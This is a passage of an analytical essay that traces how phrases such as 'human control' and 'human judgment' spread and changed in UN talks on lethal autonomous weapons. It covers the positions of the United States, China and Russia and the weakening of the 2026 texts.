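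However, the July draft omitted an earlier restriction to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted the restriction restored because other targets can quickly become civilian again. For example, an army might use a bus to carry soldiers and then return it to civilian service before the weapon strikes.

| Draft | Wording | Legal effect | Pressure for change |
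|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | "appropriate control or human judgement" | Weapons without it banned | Many states wanted "human" before "control" |
| November 2024 | "context-appropriate human control and judgement" | Duty to ensure it; use without it banned | The United States and South Korea wanted "control and human judgment"; some states preferred "meaningful human control" |
| 18 December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | States "should" ensure it; no explicit ban on weapons without it | The United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" |
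| 7 July 2026 | "human judgement and control" | Requirement with specific measures | Israel and Britain supported "control and human judgment" |

For the September session, the chair suggested "control and human judgment", which again applied "human" to only one noun. In another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel says that "human judgment and control" might imply continuous human supervision of a weapon. Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the July wording but said they could accept the change. The final report affirmed the need for human control and judgment, although Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

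### Coding what delegates said

The InterAgency Institute, a think tank, built a database of what delegates said about human control in 2024. Its paper *Human Control Deadlocks on the GGE on LAWS* explains how the institute selected and coded the statements. Researchers first searched the sessions' discussions for four groups of keywords. One group contained "human control" and "appropriate control", and another contained terms for the people in charge, such as "human operator". A third covered "nominal human input", and the last contained other expressions, including "human oversight" and "human judgment".

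The researchers then removed sentences that were not about human control. They sorted the rest using a framework from a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC. It asks who exercises control, over what, when and how. For each aspect, the researchers coded the speaker's position on this scale:

| Code | Position |
|---|---|
| 4 | Supports putting this aspect of control into practice |
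| 3 | Makes a proposal that depends on it |
| 2 | Raises a difficulty and offers a solution |
| 1 | Raises a difficulty without a solution |
| 0 | Opposes putting it into practice |

Two further codes covered unclear statements and statements on other subjects. A delegate who said time limits on a weapon would be hard to apply at sea would get a 1, or a 2 if the delegate also proposed separate limits for ships.

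The coders did not see which delegation had spoken or when. Someone who expects Russia to oppose a rule might otherwise read an ambiguous Russian sentence as opposition. The blinding could not be perfect, since a delegate's arguments can reveal the country to anyone who knows the talks well.

The choice of keywords could also have excluded relevant statements. Delegates spent much of August 2024 arguing over whether "control" needed the word "human" before it. A statement that defended "control" alone, without using any of the listed expressions, would not have entered the database. The list also includes "human judgment" but not "human judgement", which could matter if the transcripts used both spellings.

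The database description gives no totals for individual delegations. InterAgency Institute's *Human control and risk* (2025) presents preliminary results from the project, which Stop Killer Robots funded. The project identified both deadlocks over putting human control into practice and newly mentioned risks. Even complete totals would measure only support for particular kinds of control, because a delegation could score 4 throughout whether it used the Pentagon's vocabulary, the campaigners' or its own.

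### Did the first state to publish set the vocabulary?

The Pentagon's strongest claim to influence rests on its definition of an autonomous weapon. Its 2012 directive defined one as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". The first rolling text defined one as a weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage a target without further intervention by a ...". Of the 18 distinct two-word sequences in the two definitions, nine appear in both, an overlap of 0.50.

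The chair's definition is much closer in wording to the Pentagon's than to the ICRC's, though the ICRC and the Pentagon describe much the same weapons. Article 36 said that the chair's definition broadly matched the scope proposed by the ICRC, which might suggest that the ICRC was the source. But the ICRC's 2021 wording, "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", shares only one of 21 distinct sequences with the chair's, an overlap of 0.05.

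The words may have reached Geneva indirectly. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, used the Pentagon's definition in a 2013 report that diplomats working on the subject knew well. The Pentagon changed "human operator" to "operator" in 2023, so the chair's text matches the older version more closely. This is consistent with the phrase having circulated among diplomats for years.

The definition changed, and by December 2025 the rolling text covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. India, Japan and Singapore had favoured including "identify", while New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain had argued that selecting a target already involves identifying it. Critics feared that the extra word would exclude some weapons from the rules.

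The United States and its allies supplied another phrase in the first rolling text, which banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attacks "cannot be anticipated and controlled". Article 36 traced the phrase to draft articles that Australia, the United States and other allies submitted in 2023. The campaigners welcomed it because it gave them a reason to demand limits on the time, area and scale of attacks. Later drafts kept the idea but changed "controlled" to "limited".

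So American wording spread, but states and campaigners used it to argue for rules that the United States opposed. A shared definition only establishes which weapons are under discussion. Article 36 could accept the Pentagon's description of an autonomous weapon and still want to ban some of the weapons it described.

The survival of "human judgment" is weaker evidence of American influence. The United States made the phrase prominent, and its objections help explain why the chair kept both nouns. But "judgment" is an ordinary word for what commanders do when they weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Austria used it in that sense in 2019 while supporting meaningful human control. Delegates could have found the word in legal writing without reading the directive.

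Campaigners can fairly claim to have made "control" the centre of the debate. After the British minister used the word, they gave it a more demanding meaning and spent years promoting it. But the phrase "meaningful human control" appears in neither the first rolling text nor the December 2025 version. By March 2025 Stop Killer Robots was telling delegates that "context-appropriate" might mean much the same as "meaningful". In January 2026 Human Rights Watch said that the content mattered more than the term. The campaigners were willing to give up the word "meaningful" if they could keep the ban and the detailed measures, but by then the text no longer included an explicit ban.

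Smaller delegations could also get a phrase into the text but had trouble keeping it there. Palestine proposed in 2023 that a weapon should still count as autonomous if a person contributed only "nominal human input". Otherwise, a developer might escape the rules by adding a button that an operator pressed without thinking. The chair included the idea in his first draft but removed it from the definition in August 2024. Panama objected that most delegations in the room had supported the idea.

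Consensus drafting explains the final combination of words better than any single author's influence does. In den Bosch was looking for language that no government would veto, and he called the rolling text his "best guess", according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. In a November 2025 paper issued by the United Nations (2025), Brazil and other states reported "growing convergence" around the combined phrase. But Sweden could read it as including meaningful human control, while Australia denied that it was an existing legal norm. In September 2026, Türkiye said that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard, according to a United Nations transcript.

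Yet the formula was still too specific for some states. India and Israel worried that it might require human control at every stage of a weapon's life. The United States proposed a replacement in March 2026, so it must have seen some harm in the term "human control". However, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon that year reportedly referred to cases where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". American officials may have found the term acceptable when they could define it through their own policy.

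A government can also endorse human control in Geneva without changing its weapons. Bode and colleagues had already found that operators of air defence systems often lack meaningful control. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) cites a 2017 estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that 89 states operate such systems. In the French-made Crotale, software detects and tracks targets, and the operator has only a limited time to override the software's choice of sensor.

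## Has China's military AI language followed earlier Western texts?

China's wording on military AI seems to come mostly from texts it had itself approved in Geneva and from older Chinese documents, although the dates make it look like a late follower. China has submitted papers on autonomous weapons to the Geneva talks since 2016, so its main phrases can be dated and compared with earlier uses elsewhere. By December 2021 it was asking for human control over weapons, more than eight years after British campaigners had begun doing so.

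### From refusing "human control" to requiring it

China at first rejected both of the competing Western phrases, the Pentagon's "human judgement" and the campaigners' "meaningful human control". *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (December 2016) dismissed both as vague and asked for a strict definition of the human role. Chinese officials therefore knew both terms by then.

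China's concerns about the weapons were still close to the campaigners'. China doubted that such a weapon could tell soldiers from civilians and said the weapon could not weigh civilian harm against military gain. It argued that national weapons reviews would not solve these problems because they differ from state to state and are not binding. China supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, modelled on the convention's existing protocol against blinding lasers.

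China's next paper, in April 2018, no longer mentioned a protocol. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, quotes it in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). China's paper defined autonomous weapons by five traits and recommended "human-machine interaction" to prevent killing caused by "breakaway from human control". That last phrase reflects a fear of runaway machines but doesn't specify what an operator must know or decide.

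On 13 April 2018, a few days after the paper appeared, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban after all. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed this and added China to its list of supporters, which grew to 26. But China wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production.

The United States may have influenced China's 2018 list of traits. In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), it had suggested that the expert group identify characteristics instead of negotiating a definition, and five months later China listed some. However, China may simply have been responding to the UN chair, since the characteristics of these weapons were also on the April agenda and the chair's summary describes four approaches that delegates discussed.

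On 13 December 2021 China submitted a broader paper, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). China now said that weapons "must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. It asked countries to treat humans as "the final subject of responsibility", to avoid damaging "global strategic balance and stability" and to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage".

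China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, said the paper drew on years of discussion under the convention and on the useful practices of various countries, according to a Chinese state television report on the news site Huanqiu (2021). He did not name the countries. The Pentagon had published its ethical principles for AI in February 2020, including a requirement that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO had adopted its own on 21 October 2021, less than eight weeks before China's paper.

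The Geneva discussions had the clearest influence on China's language. China's paper calls for human-machine interaction "across the entire life cycle of weapons", taking account of "the combat environment and the characteristics of weapons". This closely follows the 2019 guiding principle on human-machine interaction, which also mentions the life cycle. China had joined the consensus on the 2019 principles, so it was repeating a text it had helped to agree on.

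The military paper also had a domestic source, an ethics code for AI in general that a committee under China's science ministry published in September 2021. The code included three ideas that reappeared in the military paper less than three months later: AI should always remain under human control, people should be able to stop a system at any time, and humans bear final responsibility. Even if the Pentagon's principles influenced Chinese thinking about stopping AI systems, they may have done so through this civilian code.

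### After the American declaration

If the American declaration of February 2023 changed how China wrote about military AI, the change should appear in later Chinese texts. The first important one was the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which Xi announced that October. It is mainly about civilian AI, but in one passage China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to developing and using AI "in the military field".

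China had already asked for this in 2021, in much the same words. The two English sentences share nine of 35 distinct two-word sequences (an overlap of 0.26), and their differences are mostly grammatical. The initiative includes none of the detailed measures in the American declaration, such as senior review of high-consequence uses.

China's defence ministry also kept to its earlier wording. On 30 November 2023 a journalist asked about reports that China and the United States might agree to restrict the unsupervised military use of AI. According to the ministry's transcript (2023), the spokesman Wu Qian replied that weapons must remain "forever under human control" (永远处于人类控制之下). Li Song had used the same ten characters in 2021.

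In April 2025 China answered a UN request for views with *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). It repeated its positions on human control, final responsibility and absolute military advantage. It dropped the demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, the reference to human-machine interaction and the phrase "strategic stability", though it still warned against miscalculation and an arms race. A sentence about testing AI according to its level of risk comes almost word for word from the civilian part of China's own 2023 initiative, so it is probably not a response to the American interest in testing.

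China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted in Geneva that November, does not mention human control, although delegates were then arguing over that phrase in the rolling text. But on 15 June 2026 Li's successor, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that weapons should remain under human control "at all times", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

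The English and Chinese texts of the November 2025 paper also differ. The English text describes the convention as a platform for "exploring and agreeing on possible recommendations on options" about autonomous weapons, a stock phrase from an early mandate of the expert group. The Chinese text describes it as a platform for regulating (规范) the military use of such technology. A search for borrowed UN phrases would therefore find this one only in the English text.

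The opposite problem occurs when one Chinese phrase has two English translations, which a program might count as different phrases. In 2021, Li Song spoke of *juedui junshi youshi*, which the foreign ministry translates as "absolute military advantage". In the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, it appears as "absolute military superiority".

### Where the main phrases came from

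"Strategic stability" began as a Western term. American and Soviet negotiators used it to mean a nuclear balance in which neither side would gain by striking first. But China and Russia issued a joint statement on strategic stability in 2016, so by 2021 Chinese diplomats did not need to take the term from an American document about AI. China also gave it a wider meaning that included mutual trust and a warning against seeking superiority.

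The warning about absolute advantage has no obvious Western model. American documents tend to present technological leadership as a goal, and a 2019 order on AI is called *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. But Chinese diplomats have condemned "hegemony" for decades. By 2018, as Kania notes, Beijing was accusing the United States of "cyber hegemonism" and calling for a "community of shared future" in cyberspace. The 2021 paper applies both ideas to military AI.

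The expert group had already agreed in 2018 that humans must remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", as quoted in Scoop's *Autonomous weapons that kill must be banned, insists UN*. China's phrase "final subject of responsibility" expresses a similar principle in the vocabulary of its civilian ethics code.

In the table below, "taken over" means China used much the same wording or model as an earlier foreign or UN text. "Reworked" means the idea had appeared elsewhere but China changed its wording or scope. "Home-grown" means the closest earlier source is Chinese.

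| Phrase or idea | Chinese paper | Earlier source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban modelled on the blinding-laser protocol | 2016 | Convention's 1995 protocol | Taken over |
| Five traits of an autonomous weapon | 2018 | American proposal to list characteristics, 2017; no earlier list with these five | Home-grown list, possibly in an American format |
| Weapons "under human control" | Required from 2021 | British government and campaigners, 2013 | Reworked, without "meaningful" |
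| Human-machine interaction across the life cycle | 2021 | Geneva guiding principles, 2019 | Taken over from a text China had approved |
| Ability to suspend a weapon at any time | 2021 | Pentagon principles, 2020; Chinese ethics code, 2021 | Reworked |
| Humans as "the final subject of responsibility" | 2021 | Expert group, 2018; Chinese ethics code, 2021 | Reworked |
| "Strategic balance and stability" | 2021 | American–Soviet nuclear talks; Chinese–Russian statement, 2016 | Reworked |
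| No "absolute military advantage" or hegemony | 2021 | Older Chinese diplomacy | Home-grown |
| Balance between defence and humanitarian concerns | 2022 | Russian paper, 2018; the law of war | Taken over, probably from a common source |
| "People-centered" military AI | 2025 | Chinese political slogan of the 2000s; G20 statement on "human-centered" AI, 2019 | Home-grown, with foreign parallels |

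None of the ten rows points clearly to an American document as the direct source. American documents may still have had an effect, especially as Li acknowledged learning from other countries. But the shared phrases could have come from so many other sources that they add little evidence beyond his remark.

### The five-trait test

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed combining bans and regulation in 2021, so the structure was not new. The paper draws a more distinctive line between the two categories, reusing the five traits from China's 2018 paper to propose a ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics".

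Take an invented weapon, a small drone that an army launches to hunt armoured vehicles over a wide area for six hours.

| Trait | What China means by it | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, and the means to deliver it | Yes, it carries a warhead |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Yes, nobody directs it after launch |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop it once it has started | Yes, it has no radio link |
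| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it attacks only what it classifies as an armoured vehicle |
| Evolution | It learns and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Yes, it changes its own criteria for recognising vehicles |

The drone has four of the five traits, so China's proposed ban would not cover it. Suppose that after three hours it starts to classify tractors as armoured vehicles, and nobody can notice the mistake or call the drone back. A lawyer might argue that it has become indiscriminate, but its maker could reply that it still selects targets, but makes errors in doing so.

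The drone is not "acceptable" either. China says that weapons in that category are "always under human control" and that people can suspend them at any time, and neither is true of this drone. It therefore falls between the two categories. A government that took the whole paper seriously would not deploy it, but China leaves each country to decide its own regulatory measures, so the proposal would not stop a less careful government from doing so.

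Five traits that a weapon either has or lacks give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the proposed ban covers one. It leaves out 15 of the 16 combinations that include lethality, but the combinations are not equally likely, so this doesn't mean the ban would miss 15 out of every 16 real weapons. China also says the basic characteristics are "not limited to" these five. If an unacceptable weapon had to meet further conditions, the ban would be even narrower.

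Even the one ban, on weapons with all five traits, would prohibit hardly anything that is now lawful, because any such weapon kills indiscriminately and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons. A protocol could still make that rule more explicit.

The rolling text uses a much lower threshold. The drone meets its definition of an autonomous weapon, and under the July 2026 draft a state would have had to ensure "human judgement and control" over it. China and the chair both used the words "human control", but China's proposed ban would apply only to weapons that lacked several other safeguards as well as human control.

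Other governments have proposed narrow bans too. In June 2022, two months before the date on China's paper, seven states suggested prohibiting weapons "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Article 36 called this language "a political and intellectual dead end". Someone could argue that a drone nobody can stop is still within a chain of command because a commander launched it.

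### China's reasons

In its 2022 paper, China argues that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences and restrict peaceful technology. Autonomy is not dangerous in every part of a weapon or every type of aircraft. For example, a reconnaissance drone that navigates by itself does not decide whom to kill. States should therefore agree first on what they are regulating, or the talks will get harder as they broaden.

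China treats the blinding-laser protocol as its model of a ban that major powers can accept. It prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not the lasers that armies use to measure distances. China similarly uses its five traits to try to isolate a weapon that almost everyone would condemn.

Chinese delegates do not consider their definition narrow, according to interviews in a study quoted by *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post on an online forum. They thought weapons with no human oversight might soon exist, particularly in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. On this view, the 2022 paper is a precaution against American weapons as well as a way to protect Chinese ones.

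China also distrusts rules written by its rivals. In a 2023 Tsinghua University report on global AI security governance, Zhu and Su argue that the United States and Europe use voluntary "soft rules" to build their own advantage. China's foreign ministry similarly opposes "man-made barriers" in science in its 2021 position paper, and asks developed countries to help developing ones govern AI. This distrust helps explain why Beijing might accept an idea but prefer to state it in a Chinese or UN document.

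Another Tsinghua report is less optimistic about the laser precedent. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023), who drew on 21 interviews with members of national delegations, point out that armies may still use powerful lasers against satellites. They think a new protocol on autonomous weapons is possible but doubt that it would impose strict requirements for human control.

### What critics think China is doing

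Kania suspects that the narrow definition helps Beijing because it lets China support a ban without giving up weapons it wants. The definition would exclude any weapon that has an emergency shutdown or can distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets. In 2011, the Chinese military's dictionary had defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" far more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. On the day China called for a ban, its air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

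Kania also considers whether Beijing hoped to put pressure on democracies, whose armed forces are more exposed to public opinion. But she doubts that China would release weapons it could not control. Its military prefers centralised command and hesitates to trust even its own officers with much independence. Chinese leaders could therefore want human control for reasons unrelated to campaigners or the Pentagon.

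In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), Kania describes large Chinese investments in robotics and swarming but cautions that outsiders can't easily judge how sophisticated the weapons are. This supports her view that China wants to keep its options open, but it doesn't show that China has built anything that breaks its own stated rule.

In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako notes that China kept the five-trait threshold through the 2025 sessions. In October 2025 it supported a binding instrument only "when the conditions are mature", which lets Beijing endorse a treaty in principle without saying when it would negotiate one. Mako also criticises China for revealing very little about its legal reviews of new weapons, though he says the same of other major powers.

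But Mako overstates China's position when he writes that it requires "meaningful human control". China called that phrase vague in 2016, and its papers of 2021, 2022 and 2025 do not use it. His description implies that Beijing adopted the campaigners' standard, but it adopted only the word "control".

Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, explain China's mixed position through competing practices in its economy, scientific research, armed forces and diplomacy, without assuming a single deceptive plan. Each practice encourages a different idea of how much autonomy a machine should have. China repeatedly supports a legal ban on autonomous weapons, but defines them narrowly enough to protect uses of AI that it considers beneficial.

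Asking whether "China" adopted a phrase may be too simple. A diplomat might learn the language of human control in Geneva while engineers continue to treat greater autonomy as a technical goal. The diplomat's speech would then be evidence of influence on the foreign ministry, but not on the people designing weapons.

### Why American and Chinese texts may be vague in the same way

In *"Autonomous weapons" as a geopolitical signifier in a national power play* (2022), Bächle and Bareis compare American and Chinese papers from the Geneva talks with other government documents on military AI from 2011 to 2021. They argue that both governments use unclear definitions strategically, since uncertainty about what counts as an autonomous weapon can help them deter an opponent or delay regulation. Both also combine sober legal language with displays of national strength.

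Rivals' statements might also resemble each other because the rivals have similar interests. Neither the United States nor China wants rules that restrict weapons it may need, so both can arrive independently at general promises about law and responsibility that leave room for new weapons.

The comparison has weaknesses as a test of borrowing. Bächle and Bareis do not read Chinese, so they used only documents with suitable translations. They say this suits their purpose because such documents address foreign allies and adversaries. But it means they could not have noticed a UN phrase that was in an English version but not the Chinese one. They also say "autonomous" has no direct equivalent in Mandarin, although Kania gives the word Chinese texts use, *zizhu* (自主). Its associations may differ from those of the English word, but Chinese diplomats have a standard term for these weapons.

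### Did China influence anyone else?

Beijing has presented itself as a first adopter. Xinhua (2021) reported that Li Song described the 2021 position paper as the first of its kind under the convention. Three days after he submitted it, China Daily's *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021) praised it as part of an effort to "actively lead" international security governance. The claim to be first is reasonable if it refers to a general paper on military AI in that forum, but the Pentagon and NATO had already published their own principles elsewhere.

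China and the United States were both responding to the expert group's 2018 agenda when they wrote about human-machine interaction. China recommended it in its paper of April 2018, and the United States submitted a paper with "Human-Machine Interaction" in its title that August. The order of the papers might suggest Chinese influence, but the agenda already contained the phrase, and the American title repeats the wording of the agenda item.

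China's language also resembles an earlier Russian text. In an April 2018 paper, Russia praised the convention for its "reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and legitimate defense interests of States". Four years later, China asked countries to balance "legitimate defense development and humanitarian concerns". China may have taken the wording from Russia, but balancing military needs against humanity is also a basic idea of the law of war.

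China's most original contribution has not spread far. The chair's drafts do not require a weapon to be impossible to stop or able to learn for it to count as autonomous. The UN did circulate the 2023 initiative, including its military passage, as an official document. This made the text easier for other governments to find but did not commit anyone to it.

Chinese researchers do not credit Beijing with changes in American language either. Zhu and colleagues write that the United States began with "human judgement" and gradually accepted "human control" because of pressure from campaigners and developing countries that wanted a ban. Since they wrote, Washington has again refused "human control" in Geneva, so even that influence may have been temporary.

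## Has Russia adopted, resisted or rewritten others' language?

Russian diplomats have used the phrase "human control" in Geneva for years, and in 2026 they were more comfortable with it than American diplomats. But they insist that each state decide for itself what such control involves, and they oppose any new rule that would define it for all states.

### What Russia accepts, rejects and rephrases

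A 2022 study by Anna Nadibaidze found that Russia had consistently opposed a treaty, an additional protocol, a political declaration and even a code of conduct on autonomous weapons. Its delegates mainly argued that the law of war already covers every weapon and that it was too early to regulate weapons that did not yet exist. In a 2017 paper, Russia complained of a lack of "working samples".

In 2021 Russia also argued that the weapons could reduce mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state, although it said nobody had built such weapons. The United States makes a similar argument about humanitarian benefits. Both armies want more autonomy in their weapons, so each could have arrived at the argument independently.

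Russia's position had barely changed by September 2026, when a Russian delegate spoke at a meeting to prepare for that November's review conference. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he called the position "unchanged". He said that existing law was fully applicable and that Russia saw no convincing case for "preventive" restrictions. He described human control as important for complying with the law but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to states. Russia had used that phrase to make the same point in its 2018 working paper.

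Russia was once more open to the campaigners' full phrase, "meaningful human control", and conceded in 2017 that it might be a useful idea for the talks. By April 2018 its delegates worried that others could misuse the term for political purposes, and in 2019 they called such concepts "purely subjective" and unrelated to law. Campaigners were using the phrase to argue for a ban by then, so Russian diplomats may have been reacting to that more than to the words. A text search for the phrase could miss part of this history, because it appears as "significant" human control in the English version of the 2018 paper that Nadibaidze quotes.

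Russia accepts that humans remain responsible for these weapons. In September 2021 its representative argued that states must define human control for themselves because they and their citizens bear full responsibility for the technology. Other governments use human responsibility as a reason for common standards, but Russia tied it to national sovereignty, much as the rulers in Acharya's account of localisation tied foreign ideas to beliefs they already held.

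Russia similarly pairs humanitarian concerns with military ones. It praised the "reasonable balance" between the two in its 2018 paper and used the same phrase in its 2025 *Statement by Russia*. That year it also called it "counterproductive" to move the subject to other forums, including the wider United Nations.

Russia took the same approach to military AI in general. It sent the UN Secretary-General a national submission on the subject, as a General Assembly resolution had invited states to do. A later Russian statement referred to that submission for details and called the Geneva expert group the best forum for the discussion. Geneva suits Russia because it has a veto there, whereas in the General Assembly in New York it can only vote no. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) lists ten paragraphs that Russia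 opposed in that year's resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia abstained on every other paragraph put to a separate vote, so it did at least distinguish between them.

### Great-power identity as an explanation

Nadibaidze argues that Russia's view of itself as a great power helps explain its position. She searched the records of the convention's meetings from 2013 to 2022 for Russian papers and audio recordings of Russian speeches, in Russian and English. She then read the relevant ones for what they revealed about international rules, human control and technology. She interpreted the statements in light of Russian foreign policy rather than counting words such as "multipolarity". She says that her method cannot establish a simple causal link between identity and policy.

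She gives most weight to two aims of Russian leaders: a world with several centres of power, and equal treatment by the other great powers. She sees the first in Russia's 2018 warning against dividing weapons into "bad" and "good" ones to suit a particular group of states. Russia also wanted the experts who defined the weapons to come from all regions. The second aim helps explain Russia's attachment to consensus, which gives it a veto in Geneva like the one it has in the UN Security Council.

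Nadibaidze thinks strategic interest cannot be the whole explanation. Most analysts believe Russia is behind the United States and China in AI, and a country that is behind should welcome limits on the leaders, but Russia does not. This is a real puzzle, but it has strategic answers. A country that is behind may fear that new rules would make the gap permanent, or that the leaders would ignore them. Russia also had something to lose from a treaty, because it was fairly advanced in military robotics, by Nadibaidze's own account, and had tested some systems in Syria.

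Other governments without Russia's grievances have taken similar positions. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, lists the United States, Britain, India and Israel alongside Russia as opponents of new rules at the December 2021 review conference. Russia's identity may therefore explain its suspicious tone and its attention to who proposes a rule better than it explains its opposition to new rules.

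In the same study, Nadibaidze suggested that campaigners rely less on humanitarian arguments, which Russia distrusts, and more on global security and technical problems such as malfunctions and hacking. In September 2026, however, Russia and the United States reportedly removed not only the reference to ethics from the experts' report but also the words "predictable" and "reliable", which are technical standards.

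### How the experts' report lost its safeguards

The expert group had until Friday 4 September 2026 to finish three years of work. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the chair's draft as it stood or strengthen it, and warned that anything less would undo their progress. Most delegations supported the draft. But that day Le Poidevin (2026), citing two diplomatic sources, reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that Russia and the United States had proposed late changes and deletions.

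That evening the chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group adopted the report in the early hours of Saturday. According to Human Rights Watch, the report no longer referred to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Its scope had also narrowed from all international law to the law of war.

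IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a later Washington Post report on how this happened. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left the room. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. The American and Russian diplomats also removed a requirement that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack. The Post relied on three unnamed people and on documents it had seen, and neither government responded to its questions.

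None of these accounts shows which deletions were Russian and which were American. A week later Austria complained in an open meeting about "important paragraphs deleted" at the last minute, but blamed "a few delegations" without naming them. More is known about American lobbying. Le Poidevin reports that Washington formally asked at least six countries to support its position on the draft, and that it wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty. Russia, India and Türkiye supported that view.

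The report kept some of the meaning of the deleted words. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that it still required people to be able to understand how a weapon would be used and what effects to expect, which preserves part of what "predictable" meant. The report also kept a requirement for control and human judgment. Human Rights Watch, which had warned against anything weaker than the draft, now called the result "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". It wanted states to open those negotiations in November, so it had a reason to describe the weakened text favourably.

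Some of the late changes may even have widened the report's scope. Earlier drafts described an autonomous weapon as a set of "functionally integrated" parts. The adopted definition requires only that the parts be "operating together" and capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this could cover sensors and software that only feed information to a weapon, and might subject them to legal review. In den Bosch said the new wording meant the same as the old and avoided terms that delegations understood differently.

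The deletions are particularly odd for the United States. 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese digest of the coverage, includes the Post's finding that several deleted provisions resembled ones in the Pentagon's 2023 directive. American diplomats may have been refusing to accept internationally what their government already required at home, or they may have expected the domestic rules to change, because in June President Trump had ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon had not published the new version by late September.

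Russia welcomed the weakened report and hoped the review conference would endorse it. But Russia did not want the report to lead to negotiations, and said the expert group should "remain a forum for discussions".

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The November conference began with a more ambitious text. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed that states negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The convention usually sets binding rules through protocols and already has five. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish a year sooner.

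Russia first objected to the procedure. Løvold (2026) had predicted in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia would challenge the custom of letting observers such as the European Union speak. Russia did so when the conference opened on 16 November, and *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) describes the disruption that followed.

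The negotiators then moved into closed meetings, so what follows relies on what participants told journalists. Løvold gives the most detailed account. By Thursday evening the main parts of Schialer's text were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed on. Someone had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". Other additions limited the future text mainly to clarifying or codifying existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

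On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, although few delegates seemed to know what that was. The treaty's supporters then made concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The proposal changed from a framework protocol to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

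Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that also attributed the talks' failure to Russian objections.

| Change | Who sought it | Basis for saying so |
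|---|---|---|
| September: "predictable", "reliable", ethics and human review of targets removed | Russia and the United States; their separate roles are unclear | Unnamed sources and documents seen by the Washington Post |
| September: design and development removed; scope limited to the law of war | Several states, including Russia and the United States | Human Rights Watch |
| November: "protocol" became "instrument" | Treaty supporters conceded it to satisfy Russia and the United States | Løvold's account of a closed meeting |
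| November: "negotiate" became "elaborate" | Russia | Løvold; the Guardian also blamed Russian objections |
| November: "prohibitions and restrictions" removed | Russia, reportedly | Løvold's account of a closed meeting |

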